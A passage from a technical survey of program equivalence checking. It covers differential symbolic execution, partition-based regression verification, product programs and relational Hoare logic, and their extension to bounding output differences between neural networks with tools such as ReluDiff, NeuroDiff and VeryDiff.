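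Many pairs of versions still get an "unknown" answer, from which a programmer learns nothing. *PASDA* (Glock, Pichler and Pinzger, 2023) uses a variant of DSE that divides the inputs into partitions and gives a best-effort classification when it cannot find a proof. A programmer can use this classification to decide where to look first, but it is not guaranteed to be correct.

### Following only the affected paths

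DSE saves work by abstracting away unchanged code. Directed incremental symbolic execution (DiSE), a later method that Person helped develop, instead skips paths that differ from those already explored only in code that the change cannot affect.

DiSE first compares the source text to find the changed statements, then marks the branches and variable writes that those changes can affect. When it marks a branch, it also marks the statements the branch controls, and when it marks a write, it also marks the statements that may read the new value. It repeats this until there is nothing left to mark, then uses the marks to guide symbolic execution.

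Backes, Person and colleagues, in *Regression Verification using Impact Summaries*, illustrate this with two independent branches:

```
if (x > 0)  a = a + 1;  else a = a + 2;
if (y > 0)  b = b + 1;  else b = b + 2;
```

Suppose the programmer changes `x > 0` to `x <= 0`. Full symbolic execution follows four paths. DiSE marks only the first line as affected, so it follows both branches there but only one branch of the second line, which leaves two paths. With 20 more unaffected branches of this kind, full symbolic execution would follow about four million paths, while DiSE could still follow only two.

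Two paths are enough to generate tests for the changed code, but not to prove equivalence. DiSE can take either branch of an unaffected line, so it might follow y > 0 in the old version and y ≤ 0 in the new one. The two summaries would then describe different inputs.

Backes and colleagues solve this by removing the unaffected constraints from the summaries. In the example, the constraints on y and b disappear, which leaves

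```
old:  (x > 0,  a_end = a + 1)    (x ≤ 0,  a_end = a + 2)
new:  (x ≤ 0,  a_end = a + 1)    (x > 0,  a_end = a + 2)
```

These are called impact summaries. To build them safely, Backes and colleagues also mark code that the affected statements depend on, such as the writes that supply their values. They proved that two sequential programs have equivalent impact summaries exactly when their full summaries are equivalent, up to the depth at which symbolic execution stops.

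Impact summaries avoid some of the false differences that uninterpreted functions cause. In another of their examples, a function takes a number divisible by 4, adds 4 and calls a second function to test whether the result is even. The new version adds 2 instead. The result is even in both versions, but SymDiff reports a difference because the second function receives different arguments. An impact summary includes the evenness test itself, so the solver can prove the versions equivalent.

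The drawback is that an impact summary must keep every affected statement, however complicated. In the Bessel example, the analysis marks a statement inside the loop as affected, so the summary includes the loop and its powers, and the solver returns "unknown". Badihi and colleagues found that impact summaries gave the right answer for 51 of their 73 equivalent pairs and 36 of their 69 non-equivalent pairs. ARDiff solved the same 51 equivalent pairs and 12 more. But impact summaries solved three non-equivalent pairs that ARDiff did not, because the edits affected only a very small part of each method.

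DiSE originally worked within a single procedure. *A Change Impact Analysis to Characterize Evolving Program Behaviors* (Rungta, Person and Branchaud) extended it to calls between procedures. The extended analysis first marks the affected statements in each procedure separately. During symbolic execution, it then tracks how the effects of a change pass from one procedure to another through arguments, global variables and return values.

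Two other tools, ModDiff and CLEVER, build summaries for programs with several procedures. ModDiff works up from the lowest procedures and refines only the paths it needs for a proof. CLEVER checks whether a change matters to one particular caller. For example, suppose the programmer in the first example has also edited g, but only its results for negative arguments. Both versions call g only when x is at least 0, so the edit to g does not affect them. According to Badihi and colleagues, both tools drop a path within a procedure only if it contains no changed statement, so one edit on a long path makes them keep the whole path.

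### Verifying one partition at a time

If DSE or RVT runs out of time, the programmer may have no guarantee about any input of the procedure. *Partition-Based Regression Verification*, by Böhme, Oliveira and Roychoudhury, presents PRV, a method that checks inputs in groups so that an interrupted run still proves something. Each group is a differential partition, in which the two versions either agree on every input or differ on every input.

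Their example is an incomplete bug fix:

```
input(i);
a = 0;  o = 0;
i = i;              // new version: i = i + 1
if (i > 0)  a++;
if (a > 0)  o = i;
output(o);
```

The programmer wants the new version to output i + 1 for positive inputs and to leave everything else unchanged. PRV might begin with the input −1. Both versions output 0 because the test `i > 0` fails in each. In terms of the original input, the test fails in the old version when i ≤ 0 and in the new one when i + 1 ≤ 0. Both conditions hold for all i < 0, so PRV has proved that the versions agree on every negative input.

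To find an input outside this partition, PRV keeps one condition and reverses the other. The only integer with i ≤ 0 and i + 1 > 0 is 0, for which the old version outputs 0 and the new one outputs 1. Reversing the first condition gives the positive inputs, where the outputs are i and i + 1. The full result is

| Inputs | Old output | New output | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| i < 0 | 0 | 0 | No change |
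| i = 0 | 0 | 1 | Regression |
| i > 0 | i | i + 1 | Intended change |

An ordinary test suite could easily miss the regression. The inputs −1 and 1 cover every path in both versions, but the only difference they reveal is the intended one. The two versions take different branches only on input 0, and analyzing one version at a time gives no reason to test that input.

In larger programs, PRV uses only some of the branch conditions on a path. If an input never reaches a changed statement, PRV keeps the conditions that prevented this. If the input reaches a change but the outputs agree, it keeps the conditions that stopped the effect from spreading to the output. If the outputs differ, it keeps those that influenced the outputs and determined which changes ran. Branches unrelated to the change therefore do not create extra partitions.

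Böhme and colleagues prove that every input in a partition behaves like the one PRV tested, and that a completed run finds every difference. Both results assume deterministic programs and a solver that can handle the constraints. A loop can create a new partition for each number of iterations, so a run may never finish, but the proofs for the partitions already covered remain valid.

They also argue that DSE is a poor fit for this task. Without abstraction, it has to compare every old path with every new one, so two versions with 1,000 paths each give a million pairs. With abstraction, it may hide too much. In the bug-fix example, DSE could replace all the code after the edit with one symbol, O. It would then report that the versions differ wherever O(i) ≠ O(i + 1). This report would not separate the regression from the intended change or provide an input to test.

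The experiments covered 83 versions of five programs, from 20 to almost 5,000 lines long. Böhme and colleagues compared PRV with a technique that explores only the new version and skips paths without changed statements. PRV found a difference in 21% more pairs of versions and took 41% less time on average. It also exposed a regression in 48% more pairs, in 63% less time. Most of the programs contained small artificial faults, which suited PRV. For Tcas, an aircraft collision avoidance program, PRV found a difference in all 20 faulty versions, compared with 56% for the other technique.

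The advantage was less clear on six real revisions of Apache CLI, a library that reads command-line options. Both techniques found a difference every time, and PRV was slower, averaging 58 seconds against 45. But many of the differences were improvements, and PRV found actual regressions faster. In one revision from 2007, a developer introduced a new bug while trying to fix another. It took two months for someone to report the new bug and twelve for the developers to fix it. PRV took 88 seconds to produce a test that exposed it.

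These experiments measured how quickly PRV finds differences, but not what share of the inputs it had proved equivalent by the time it was interrupted, so they give little evidence of how useful its partial guarantees are in practice.

### Too many paths, too few unchanged parts

All these methods depend on symbolic execution, which is difficult when a program has many branches or a loop with no fixed limit. Păsăreanu and Visser (2009), in *A survey of new trends in symbolic execution for software testing*, explain that tools therefore limit the depth of the search or the size of the path conditions. Equivalence proved under such a limit resembles k-equivalence.

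Hiding common code often makes this limit unnecessary. ARDiff proved 60 of its 63 equivalent pairs without bounding any loop, while impact summaries needed a bound for 8 of their 51. But an edited loop is no longer common code, so these tools have to follow its iterations one by one. RVT and SymDiff handle such loops by induction, if the two versions stay similar enough from one iteration to the next.

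The solver can fail even on a short list of paths, because constraints that multiply unknown integers are undecidable in general. Both DSE and ARDiff failed on the benchmark's `sine` function, a single 148-line method with many paths and no loops.

Finally, the savings shrink as the edit grows. In Badihi and colleagues' benchmark, the edits changed an average of 12% of the statements, which left plenty of unchanged code to replace with shared symbols. If a programmer rewrites a whole procedure, DSE has nothing to replace. A small edit can have the same effect on DiSE if it changes a value that most of the program reads, because DiSE then marks nearly every statement as affected. A retrained neural network has this problem, and it also has too many paths, one for each activation pattern.

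## Running two programs as one: product programs and alignment

A product program is a single program that runs both versions on separate variables, so a claim about two runs becomes a claim about one. It allows reasoning about an edited loop by induction, without following the iterations one by one as differential symbolic execution does. The simplest kind, such as the one-assertion program shown earlier, runs the old version and then the new one. A product program can also interleave the steps of the two versions, which often makes the proof much easier.

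### Two summing loops

Both of these loops add the numbers from 1 to n, but the new one updates the sum before the counter:

```
old:  i = 0;  s = 0;  while (i < n) { i = i + 1;      s = s + i; }
new:  i = 0;  s = 0;  while (i < n) { s = s + i + 1;  i = i + 1; }
```

Suppose n is not negative. Running one version after the other gives this product program, in which the numbers 1 and 2 mark the old and new variables:

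```
i1 = 0;  s1 = 0;
while (i1 < n) { i1 = i1 + 1;  s1 = s1 + i1; }
i2 = 0;  s2 = 0;
while (i2 < n) { s2 = s2 + i2 + 1;  i2 = i2 + 1; }
assert(s1 == s2);
```

The first loop has finished before the second one starts. To compare the sums at the end, a verifier therefore needs an exact description of s1, and then a matching description of s2. The invariants are

```
first loop:    2*s1 = i1*(i1 + 1)  and  i1 ≤ n
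second loop:   2*s2 = i2*(i2 + 1)  and  i2 ≤ n  and  2*s1 = n*(n + 1)
```

When the first loop stops, i1 = n, so 2·s1 = n(n + 1). The same reasoning gives 2·s2 = n(n + 1), so the sums are equal. A weaker invariant such as s1 ≥ i1 would not be enough, because it allows many values of s1.

Now interleave the loops:

```
i1 = 0;  s1 = 0;  i2 = 0;  s2 = 0;
while (i1 < n) {
  i1 = i1 + 1;        s1 = s1 + i1;
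  s2 = s2 + i2 + 1;   i2 = i2 + 1;
}
assert(s1 == s2);
```

The whole invariant is

```
i1 = i2  and  s1 = s2
```

Each pass adds the same number to both sums and 1 to both counters, so corresponding variables stay equal. The proof needs no multiplication or formula for the sum, and it also works for negative n. If the loops added the elements of an array instead, the first pair of invariants would have to describe the sum of part of the array, which many solvers cannot express. The interleaved invariant would stay the same. This is the main argument for lock-step analysis, which advances through both versions in matched steps.

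Running the versions in sequence can still work if a tool can calculate the full formula for each loop. *Automatic Equivalence Checking of UF+IA Programs* (Lopes and Monteiro) describes a tool, CORK, that turns each loop into a recurrence. For the old loop above, the recurrence would be S(k) = S(k − 1) + k with S(0) = 0, and its solution is k(k + 1)/2. CORK can also handle calls to an uninterpreted function, which it replaces with a polynomial with unknown coefficients. However, it does not allow loops with an `if` whose outcome changes from pass to pass, and no algorithm can solve every recurrence.

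### Relational Hoare logic

We can also reason about two programs together without writing the merged program. Relational Hoare logic extends Hoare's notation {p} f {q} to pairs:

```
{P}  old | new  {Q}
```

This means that if P relates the starting states of the two versions and both terminate, then Q relates their final states. For partial equivalence, P is equality of inputs and Q is equality of outputs, as in Godlin and Strichman's rule. The name comes from Benton's (2004) *Simple Relational Correctness Proofs for Static Analyses and Program Transformations*, which treats program properties as relations between states instead of conditions on a single state. Naumann's (2020) *Thirty-seven years of relational Hoare logic* traces many of the rules to a little-known 1983 paper by Nissim Francez.

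The rule for two loops in lock-step is

```
P implies that test1 and test2 have the same value
{P and test1 and test2}   body1 | body2   {P}
------------------------------------------------------------
{P}   while (test1) body1  |  while (test2) body2   {P and not test1 and not test2}
```

For the summing loops, P is the invariant `i1 = i2 and s1 = s2`. The first line ensures that both loops stop after the same number of passes. Some rules advance only one version at a time, which is useful when an edit adds a statement.

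Gilles Barthe, Juan Manuel Crespo and César Kunz developed rules for merging two programs into an ordinary product program, so that an existing verifier can check the result. Felsing and colleagues point out that the user still has to guide the merging and supply the invariants.

Merging is awkward for machine code because both versions use the same fixed set of registers, which cannot simply be renamed. *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* avoids this problem with a logic that keeps the two states separate. It applies the logic to s2n-bignum, a cryptographic library, to prove that a fast version of a routine is equivalent to one designed for easy verification. Such a proof is useful because, as Naumann explains, a property of one version also holds for any equivalent version.

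In principle, interleaving is unnecessary, because a logic that can prove every true statement about single programs can also prove every true relation between two programs if they are run in sequence as one program. Interleaving can make proofs simpler, but this benefit is hard to make precise. Francez asked for an exact account of when the relational proof is simpler, and according to Naumann the question was still open in 2020.

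### Letting a solver find the invariant

Felsing and colleagues' tool REVE searches for the relational invariant automatically. It handles a pair of loops by treating them as one:

```
while (t1) B1;  while (t2) B2;

has the same effect as

while (t1 || t2) { if (t1) B1;  if (t2) B2; }
```

The versions share no variables, so B1 and B2 cannot interfere with each other and can run in either order. If B1 runs three times and B2 five times, the merged loop runs both bodies in the first three passes and only B2 in the last two. The invariant has to hold after both kinds of pass.

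Recursive functions work in a similar way. Felsing and colleagues use another pair that adds the numbers from 1 to n, in which the new version carries the sum along in a second parameter:

```
old:  g1(n)     { if (n <= 0) return 0;  return g1(n - 1) + n; }
new:  g2(n, s)  { if (n <= 0) return s;  return g2(n - 1, n + s); }
```

The aim is to prove that g1(n) = g2(n, 0). With SymDiff, the user would have to write a mutual summary for this pair, as in the factorial example. REVE instead introduces an unknown relation R between the arguments and results of the two functions, and lists what R has to satisfy. In simplified form, the main constraints are

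```
1.  if n1 ≤ 0 and n2 ≤ 0
       then R(n1, 0, n2, s2, s2)

2.  if n1 > 0 and n2 > 0 and R(n1 - 1, r1, n2 - 1, n2 + s2, r2)
       then R(n1, r1 + n1, n2, s2, r2)

3.  if R(n1, r1, n2, s2, r2) and n1 = n2 and s2 = 0
       then r1 = r2
```

Here r1 and r2 are the return values. The first constraint covers calls that return immediately, the second covers recursive calls, and the third states the goal. They are Horn constraints, which are if-then statements with at most one unknown relation in the conclusion. Specialised solvers can search for a formula that satisfies all of them. The solver Eldarica took about three seconds to find

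```
R:   n1 = n2   implies   r1 + s2 = r2
```

To check the second constraint, we assume that the inner calls satisfy r1 + (n2 + s2) = r2. Since n1 = n2, we can rewrite this as (r1 + n1) + s2 = r2, which is what R requires of the outer calls. The formula contains only additions, although the functions compute n(n + 1)/2.

The solver may instead prove that no suitable relation exists and return a counterexample. This counterexample is always genuine, whereas those from RVT and SymDiff can be false. The solver may also never finish. REVE's guarantees apply to programs that always terminate and whose integers have no size limit. The 2014 version did not support arrays or pointers.

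Felsing and colleagues tested REVE on 32 pairs of programs, with 16 to 53 lines of code per pair. Using the Eldarica solver, REVE proved 20 of the 23 equivalent pairs and found a counterexample for all nine non-equivalent ones, each in less than 30 seconds. RVT proved eight of the equivalent pairs. The search for an invariant depends heavily on the solver. With Z3 in place of Eldarica, REVE also found all nine counterexamples but proved only four equivalent pairs, even with ten minutes for each.

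One of REVE's three failures was the pair of `g` functions with machine integers that overflow. Another was a pair of Ackermann functions, which RVT verified in under a second. The benchmark also included one pair in three sizes, made by adding identical code to both versions. As the total grew from 22 to 42 lines, REVE's time rose from 3.9 to 8.0 seconds. In this one example, the running time depended on more than the difference between the versions.

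### Loops that fall out of step

REVE's third failure came from a pair in which two passes of one loop do the work of one pass of the other. REVE pairs loops in the order they appear in the code and then advances them pass by pass, so the variables soon stop matching. The problem is one of alignment, the choice of which points in the two versions to compare. (For neural networks, the corresponding choice is which neurons to compare.)

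Felsing and colleagues met the same problem in a practical example, a function that counts the digits of a number. The old version divides by 10 until nothing is left. The new one checks four digits per pass and divides by 10,000, which makes it about seven times faster on large numbers. REVE could not prove the two versions equivalent until the researchers rewrote the old loop by hand to do four steps per pass, and the proof then took 11.3 seconds.

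Sometimes a better alignment is easy to describe. Naumann compares an ordinary factorial loop with one that does something useful only on every second pass:

```
old:  y = x;  z = 1;
      while (y != 0) { z = z * y;  y = y - 1; }

new:  y = x;  z = 1;  w = 0;
      while (y != 0) {
        if (w % 2 == 0) { z = z * y;  y = y - 1; }
        w = w + 1;
      }
```

If both loops advance together, the old one gets ahead after two passes. The solution is to advance both when w is even and only the new one when w is odd. For x = 3 this gives

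| Versions that advance | Old y, z | New y, z | w afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 0 |
| Both | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 1 |
| New only | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 2 |
| Both | 1, 6 | 1, 6 | 3 |
| New only | 1, 6 | 1, 6 | 4 |
| Both | 0, 6 | 0, 6 | 5 |

The invariant is again that y and z are equal in the two versions. In general, Naumann describes an alignment by three conditions that determine when to advance the old version, the new version or both.

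The conditions also have to be adequate, meaning that the product program covers every pair of complete runs. Suppose a product program continues only while both loops would continue. If the old loop would make two passes and the new one three, the product stops after two, and a proof about it does not cover the third pass.

A small offset can be enough to spoil the lock-step invariant. Girka, Mentré and Régis-Gianas (2017), in *Verifiable Semantic Difference Languages*, compare two programs that add up the divisors of a positive number x, leaving out x itself. The old version tries every number from x down to 1 and subtracts x at the end. The new version starts from x − 1, so it has nothing to subtract. Their product program runs the first pass of the old loop alone and then advances both loops together, with the invariant

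```
d1 = d2   and   s1 = s2 + x
```

where d is the number being tried and s is the sum so far. The old version's final subtraction makes the sums equal.

Reordered code can be harder to align. If an edit only swaps two independent statements inside a loop, comparing the versions at the end of each pass is enough. But suppose the old version fills a table row by row and the new one fills it column by column. After the old version finishes the first row and the new one finishes the first column, they have only one filled cell in common. A product program can control when each version advances, but not the order of steps within a version. The invariant would therefore have to describe which cells each version has filled. Naumann notes that optimisations which reorder an unlimited number of steps have no obvious representation as a product program.

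### Early exits and crashes

Nimrod Partush and Eran Yahav built joint programs automatically from the textual difference between two versions. Their tool first replaces each `if` with a true-or-false variable called a guard, and makes every statement depend on the relevant guards. It can then interleave the statements of the two versions, because each statement runs only when its guards are true. An analyser examines the joint program to determine how the two versions' variables are related.

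Girka, Mentré and Régis-Gianas (2015), in *A Mechanically Checked Generation of Correlating Programs Directed by Structured Syntactic Differences*, showed that this construction is unsound for loops with an early exit. In their example, the programmer adds a `break`:

```
old:  i = 0;  while (i <= 1) { i = i + 1;  x = x + 1; }
new:  i = 0;  while (i <= 1) { i = i + 1;  x = x + 1;  break; }
```

The old version adds 2 to x and the new one adds 1. Partush and Yahav's tool translated the `break` into a jump to the end of the joint program, so the old version also stopped after one pass. Both copies of x then increased by 1, and the difference disappeared. The construction was inadequate in Naumann's sense, because it left out the rest of the old version's run.

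Girka and colleagues' repair is to make `break` switch off the guard for its own version. Slightly simplified, the loop becomes

```
go1 = (i1 <= 1);  go2 = (i2 <= 1);
while (go1 || go2) {
  if (go1) i1 = i1 + 1;
  if (go2) i2 = i2 + 1;
  if (go1) x1 = x1 + 1;
  if (go2) x2 = x2 + 1;
  if (go2) go2 = false;            // the new version's break
  if (go1) go1 = (i1 <= 1);
  if (go2) go2 = (i2 <= 1);
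}
```

After the first pass `go2` is false, so the new version does nothing more while the old one makes its second pass.

They also replaced the textual difference with a difference between syntax trees, which record how statements nest inside loops and branches. They wrote the algorithm in Coq, a system that checks every step of a proof, and proved that the joint program reproduces the runs of both versions. The proof covers only runs that terminate and assumes integers of unlimited size, although the tool outputs C code that uses machine integers. The language has no `goto`. On 23 examples, most of them 10 to 20 lines long, the analyser was more precise with the new joint programs than with the old ones on three and no less precise on the rest.

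Guards do not help when one version crashes. Suppose a bug fix changes a loop's test from `d >= 0` to `d > 0`, so that the program no longer divides by zero. A product program also has to run the faulty version, so it crashes at the same division, and we cannot prove anything about what the corrected version does afterwards. Girka and colleagues (2017) replace the product program with a "correlating oracle", a Coq program that runs two interpreters side by side, one for each version, so one can stop at a crash while the other continues.

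### Choosing the alignment from test runs

Optimising compilers often restructure loops so thoroughly that the source text gives little guidance about alignment. Churchill, Padon and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Program Alignment for Equivalence Checking*, therefore choose the alignment by watching both versions run. Their example flips all the bits in an array. The old version handles one element per pass. The new one handles two, after dealing with one element separately if the length is odd:

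```
old:  for (i = 0; i < len; i++)  flip(a[i]);

new:  p = a;
      if (len % 2 == 1) { flip the element at p;  p = p + 4;  len = len - 1; }
      while (len != 0)  { flip two elements from p;  p = p + 8;  len = len - 2; }
```

Here `p` is a memory address, and each element takes four bytes. If the new loop makes k passes, the old one makes either 2k or 2k + 1, so no fixed ratio works for every input.

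The method runs both versions on a set of test inputs and records the values of their variables. It then guesses an alignment predicate, a simple equation that should hold at matching points. A good choice here is a + 4i = p, which means both versions are about to process the same element. For an array of length 5, the equation matches the points where each version has flipped 0, 1, 3 or 5 elements. Between these points, the old version makes one pass while the new one handles the odd element, then two passes for each pass of the new loop. Arrays of even length follow the same pattern without the first single pass.

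Next, the method uses the recorded values to guess invariants for the matched points. At the loops, these include

```
p = a + 4*i      len2 = len1 - i      i ≤ len1      the two memories are equal
```

The method removes the guessed invariants it cannot prove, much as Houdini does in SymDiff. An SMT solver then checks that the remaining invariants are preserved and imply equal results, and that the alignment covers every possible pair of runs. The method also checks that neither version can advance forever while the other waits, so a successful proof covers termination too. Although the alignment and invariants are guessed from test runs, the proof holds for all inputs, and a bad guess wastes time but cannot produce a false proof.

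The tool has few equations to try. It works on x86 machine code, which has 16 general registers, and mostly tries equations of the form c1·v1 − c2·v2 = k, where v1 and v2 are registers or values on the stack. The multipliers c1 and c2 are powers of two up to 16, and at least one of them is 1.

Churchill and colleagues tested the method on 28 functions from a benchmark for vectorisation, an optimisation that processes several array elements at once. For each function, they compared lightly optimised code from one compiler with heavily optimised code from two compilers. The tool proved 55 of the 56 pairs equivalent and timed out on the other. The median proof took 45 hours of processor time and the longest took 1,166 hours, but these cost only $0.45 and $11.66 at the cloud computing prices the researchers paid.

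The selection of functions somewhat favoured the method. The researchers left out functions that call other functions or use two-dimensional arrays, and six that test loop interchange, which reorders nested loops as in the table example. They also replaced floating-point numbers with integers and assumed that different arrays do not overlap. But they removed 96 functions that neither compiler could vectorise, because they would have been too easy.

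They also verified `strlen`, the GNU C library function that measures a string's length. It is hand-optimised to read eight characters at a time, and the tool took 3.3 minutes on one processor core to prove it equivalent to a simple loop. The fast version may read a few bytes beyond the end of the string. SymDiff's check on the string-copying example would reject this, because the simple loop does not use those addresses. The extra reads are harmless on x86 processors because memory permissions there apply to whole blocks of about 4,000 bytes, and a group of eight characters never crosses from one block into the next.

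## What carried over to neural networks

Tools that compare two neural networks treat the old network as the reference, join both networks into a product and analyse them in lock-step. Researchers first did all of this with programs. The papers on networks credit earlier work on programs for the idea of using the old version as a reference, but their methods for computing bounds come mainly from tools for verifying single networks.

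### What the papers acknowledge

Paulsen and colleagues took the name "differential verification" from research on programs. They note that it had meant checking a new version of a program against the previous one, which serves as an "oracle", or source of correct answers. A network with truncated weights is in that sense a new version, and the original network is its oracle. The paper they cite for the earlier meaning, by Lahiri and colleagues on differential assertion checking, is the only one of their 52 references about comparing versions of a program. They cite nothing on RVT, differential symbolic execution or product programs.

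The same group named more sources in its next paper, *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020), which "draws inspiration" from regression testing, differential assertion checking, differential fuzzing and incremental symbolic execution. One of the papers it cites introduced DiSE, the method that follows only the paths a change can affect. Another extended incremental symbolic execution to concurrent programs. Chao Wang co-wrote that paper before the two on networks.

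Teuber and colleagues describe product networks as similar to product programs, citing Barthe, Crespo and Kunz, but do not say that one was derived from the other. In *QEBVerif*, Zhang, Song and Sun (2022) credit ReluDiff as the inspiration for their method for quantized networks, which connects the method to work on programs only indirectly.

The stated influence is mostly on how to pose the problem. SymDiff looks for an assertion that fails only in the new version, whereas ReluDiff has no assertions and bounds how far apart two numbers can be. It computes these bounds by interval analysis, which ReluVal already used on single networks. Interval analysis comes from program analysis, but not from the work on comparing versions. Lock-step analysis looks like a closer match, since ReluDiff advances through matched layers much as REVE advances through matched loops. Paulsen and colleagues use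 the word "lock-step" but cite none of the earlier work on it, so their papers are evidence of a resemblance but not of an influence.

### Why a network could not be proved equal to itself

ReluVal and DeepPoly failed to prove a network equal to its own copy when given the product network, which subtracts one output from the other.

Suppose both networks compute max(0, x) for x between −1 and 1. As long as a unit is always on or always off, a verifier can describe its output exactly by a formula in x, and two identical formulas cancel. This unit may be on or off, so no linear formula fits. ReluVal replaces the formula with the interval [0, 1], which no longer depends on x. It does the same for the copy, and the subtraction gives

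```
[0, 1] − [0, 1] = [-1, 1]
```

Splitting the input range at 0 solves the problem, because the unit is then off in one half and on in the other. ReluVal splits ranges automatically and would eventually succeed, but a large network may need an enormous number of splits. DeepPoly does not split ranges, so more time does not help.

Paulsen and colleagues also compared a small network with a copy whose weights they had rounded to whole numbers. The network has two inputs and two hidden layers of two units each. They bounded the difference between the outputs in three ways:

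| Method | Bounds on the difference | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse each network alone, then subtract | −25.76 to 22.93 | 48.69 |
| Analyse the product network | −21.36 to 19.13 | 40.49 |
| Analyse matched neurons in lock-step | −0.53 to 6.81 | 7.34 |

The product network helps only slightly. It resembles the product program that ran one summing loop to the end before starting the other, so that the verifier had to describe each sum exactly. A verifier for networks can only approximate each output, and the errors in the two approximations add up when it subtracts one from the other. Interleaving the loops removed the need for exact descriptions, and lock-step analysis does much the same for networks.

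### Carrying the difference forward

ReluDiff requires the two networks to have matching neurons. For each matched pair, it computes a difference bound, an interval that contains the new neuron's value minus the old one's. It works through the layers in order, using each layer's bounds to compute the next layer's.

Let a be the value of a neuron in the old network and a′ the value of its partner. A connection multiplies them by the weights w and w′. We want to bound w′a′ − wa without first bounding the two products separately. Adding and subtracting w′a gives

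```
w'a' − wa  =  w'a' − w'a  +  w'a − wa
           =  w'(a' − a)  +  (w' − w)a
```

The outgoing difference is the incoming difference times the new weight, plus the old value times the change in weight. The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the difference this layer introduces. A neuron with several inputs adds up the results for its connections.

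For 2.1x and 2x with x between −1 and 1, separate intervals gave a difference of [−4.1, 4.1]. With the rule, the first part is 0 because the inputs are equal. The second part is x times −0.1, which gives the exact answer, [−0.1, 0.1].

The next step applies the ReLU to both values. Each unit may be always on, always off, or on for some inputs and off for others, so there are nine combinations. If both units are always on, the difference stays the same, and if both are always off, it becomes 0. Two of the other cases take more work.

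Suppose the old unit is always on, while the new one may be on or off. Let n be the value entering the old unit and n + d the value entering the new one. The old unit outputs n. If n + d is positive, the new unit outputs n + d, so the difference is still d. Otherwise the new unit outputs 0, and the difference is −n. In both situations the result is the larger of the two numbers:

```
ReLU(n + d) − n  =  max(−n, d)
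```

If n lies in [1, 3] and d lies in [−2, 0.5], the difference after the ReLU also lies in [−2, 0.5]. Bounding the two outputs separately gives the wider interval [0, 3.5] − [1, 3] = [−3, 2.5].

Now suppose each unit may be on or off. Changing a ReLU's input by d changes its output by an amount between 0 and d, whether d is positive or negative. So if the two units' inputs differ by an amount in [−0.1, 0.1], their outputs do too, even though we do not know which units are on.

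We can put these steps together in a network with one hidden unit:

```
old:  1.1 · max(0, 2.1x)
new:  1.0 · max(0, 2.0x)
```

Before the ReLU the difference lies in [−0.1, 0.1], and it still does afterwards. The old unit outputs something in [0, 2.1], and the last weight changes by −0.1. The rule gives

```
1.0 · [-0.1, 0.1]  +  (-0.1) · [0, 2.1]  =  [-0.31, 0.1]
```

The true range is [−0.31, 0], so only the upper limit is too loose. Subtracting the two output ranges would give [−2.31, 2].

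With this method, proving a network equal to itself is trivial. The inputs are equal and no weight changes, so both parts of the rule are 0 in every layer, however many units may switch on or off. The proof takes one pass and doesn't depend on what the network computes. RVT gets the same advantage from congruence, and REVE from the invariant that matched variables are equal. A difference bound is more flexible than either because it can also describe values that are nearly equal.

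The bounds can still grow from layer to layer, because every weight multiplies the differences that reach it. When they become too wide, ReluDiff splits the input region and repeats the analysis on each part. It chooses which input to split by estimating how strongly each one affects the difference between the outputs. In one example by Paulsen and colleagues, the first input has the larger effect on the output of the old network, so ReluVal would split it. But the two networks process that input almost identically and differ mostly in how they process the second, so ReluDiff splits the second. DiSE likewise concentrates on the parts of a program that a change affects.

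In 2020, ReluDiff was a large improvement over ReluVal and DeepPoly. Paulsen and colleagues took 49 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, digit recognition and recognising a person's activity from phone sensors. They shortened the weights from 32 to 16 bits and tried to prove 842 properties, with a 30-minute limit for each. ReluDiff proved 745, ReluVal proved 413 and DeepPoly proved fewer than either. On one group of 42 aircraft networks, ReluVal checked more than 66 million parts of the input region and ReluDiff checked about 66,000.

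The benchmark suited the method because shortening weights to 16 bits changes them very little. Even so, ReluDiff proved only 22 of 100 cases on the largest digit network, which has 4,096 hidden units, when every pixel could vary by up to three shades of grey.

### Sloping bounds and shared symbols

ReluDiff usually replaces the difference with two fixed numbers when a unit may be on or off. This discards the information about how the difference depends on the input. In NeuroDiff, Paulsen and Wang use sloping bounds instead. If the difference d before the ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then the difference afterwards lies between

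```
l(u − d)/(u − l)    and    u(d − l)/(u − l)
```

For d in [−0.1, 0.1], these bounds are d/2 − 0.05 and d/2 + 0.05. The gap between them is 0.1 for every input, half the gap between the fixed limits −0.1 and 0.1. The bounds also keep d as a formula in the inputs, so parts of it can cancel in later layers.

NeuroDiff can also represent the difference at a hidden unit with its own symbol. Suppose two paths lead from that unit to the output, and one adds the difference while the other subtracts it. If the difference lies in [−0.1, 0.1], interval arithmetic gives a result of [−0.2, 0.2], whereas using a symbol s gives s − s = 0. Every symbol slows the computation, and adding one in a later layer removes those from earlier layers. NeuroDiff therefore limits the number of symbols and uses them mainly in the first layers, where errors have the most remaining layers to grow through.

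These changes work much better together. On the largest digit network, with pixels varying by up to eight shades, an improved version of ReluDiff bounded the output difference at 3.80 on average in one pass. Sloping bounds alone reduced this to 2.39 and symbols alone to 3.77, but both together reduced it to 1.30. With a tolerance of 0.01 on the aircraft networks, NeuroDiff proved one property for 41 of 45 pairs, while the improved ReluDiff proved it for 15.

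Teuber and colleagues' tool, VeryDiff, represents values with zonotopes. A zonotope describes each value as a constant plus multiples of symbols that range from −1 to 1. Since several values can share a symbol, the description records how they vary together. For example, if x ranges from −1 to 1, it can itself be a symbol, and 2x − 2.1x is exactly −0.1x.

A ReLU that may be on or off adds a fresh symbol to cover the approximation error. The standard method gives these forms, where p and q are the fresh symbols:

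```
old:  max(0, 2.1x)   becomes   1.05x + 0.525 + 0.525p
new:  max(0, 2x)     becomes   x + 0.5 + 0.5q
```

Subtracting the first from the second gives

```
-0.05x − 0.025 + 0.5q − 0.525p
```

which ranges from −1.1 to 1.05. The shared x almost cancels, but p and q do not, because nothing links the errors in the two networks. VeryDiff therefore computes a differential zonotope, a third one that follows the difference itself. It starts from −0.1x and adds one fresh symbol r for the pair of ReLUs, giving −0.05x + 0.05r. This ranges from −0.1 to 0.1.

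On one set of digit networks, VeryDiff proved epsilon-equivalence in about 15 times as many cases with the differential zonotope as without it. In the cases that both VeryDiff and NeuroDiff solved, VeryDiff's median speedup over NeuroDiff was 43 on aircraft networks and 4.5 on digit networks.

### Are general verifiers enough?

General verifiers have improved greatly since ReluVal and DeepPoly. According to Teuber and colleagues, Habeeb and Prabhakar (2024) challenged the view that product networks are an inefficient way to prove equivalence. If Habeeb and Prabhakar were right, separate tools for comparing networks would be hard to justify.

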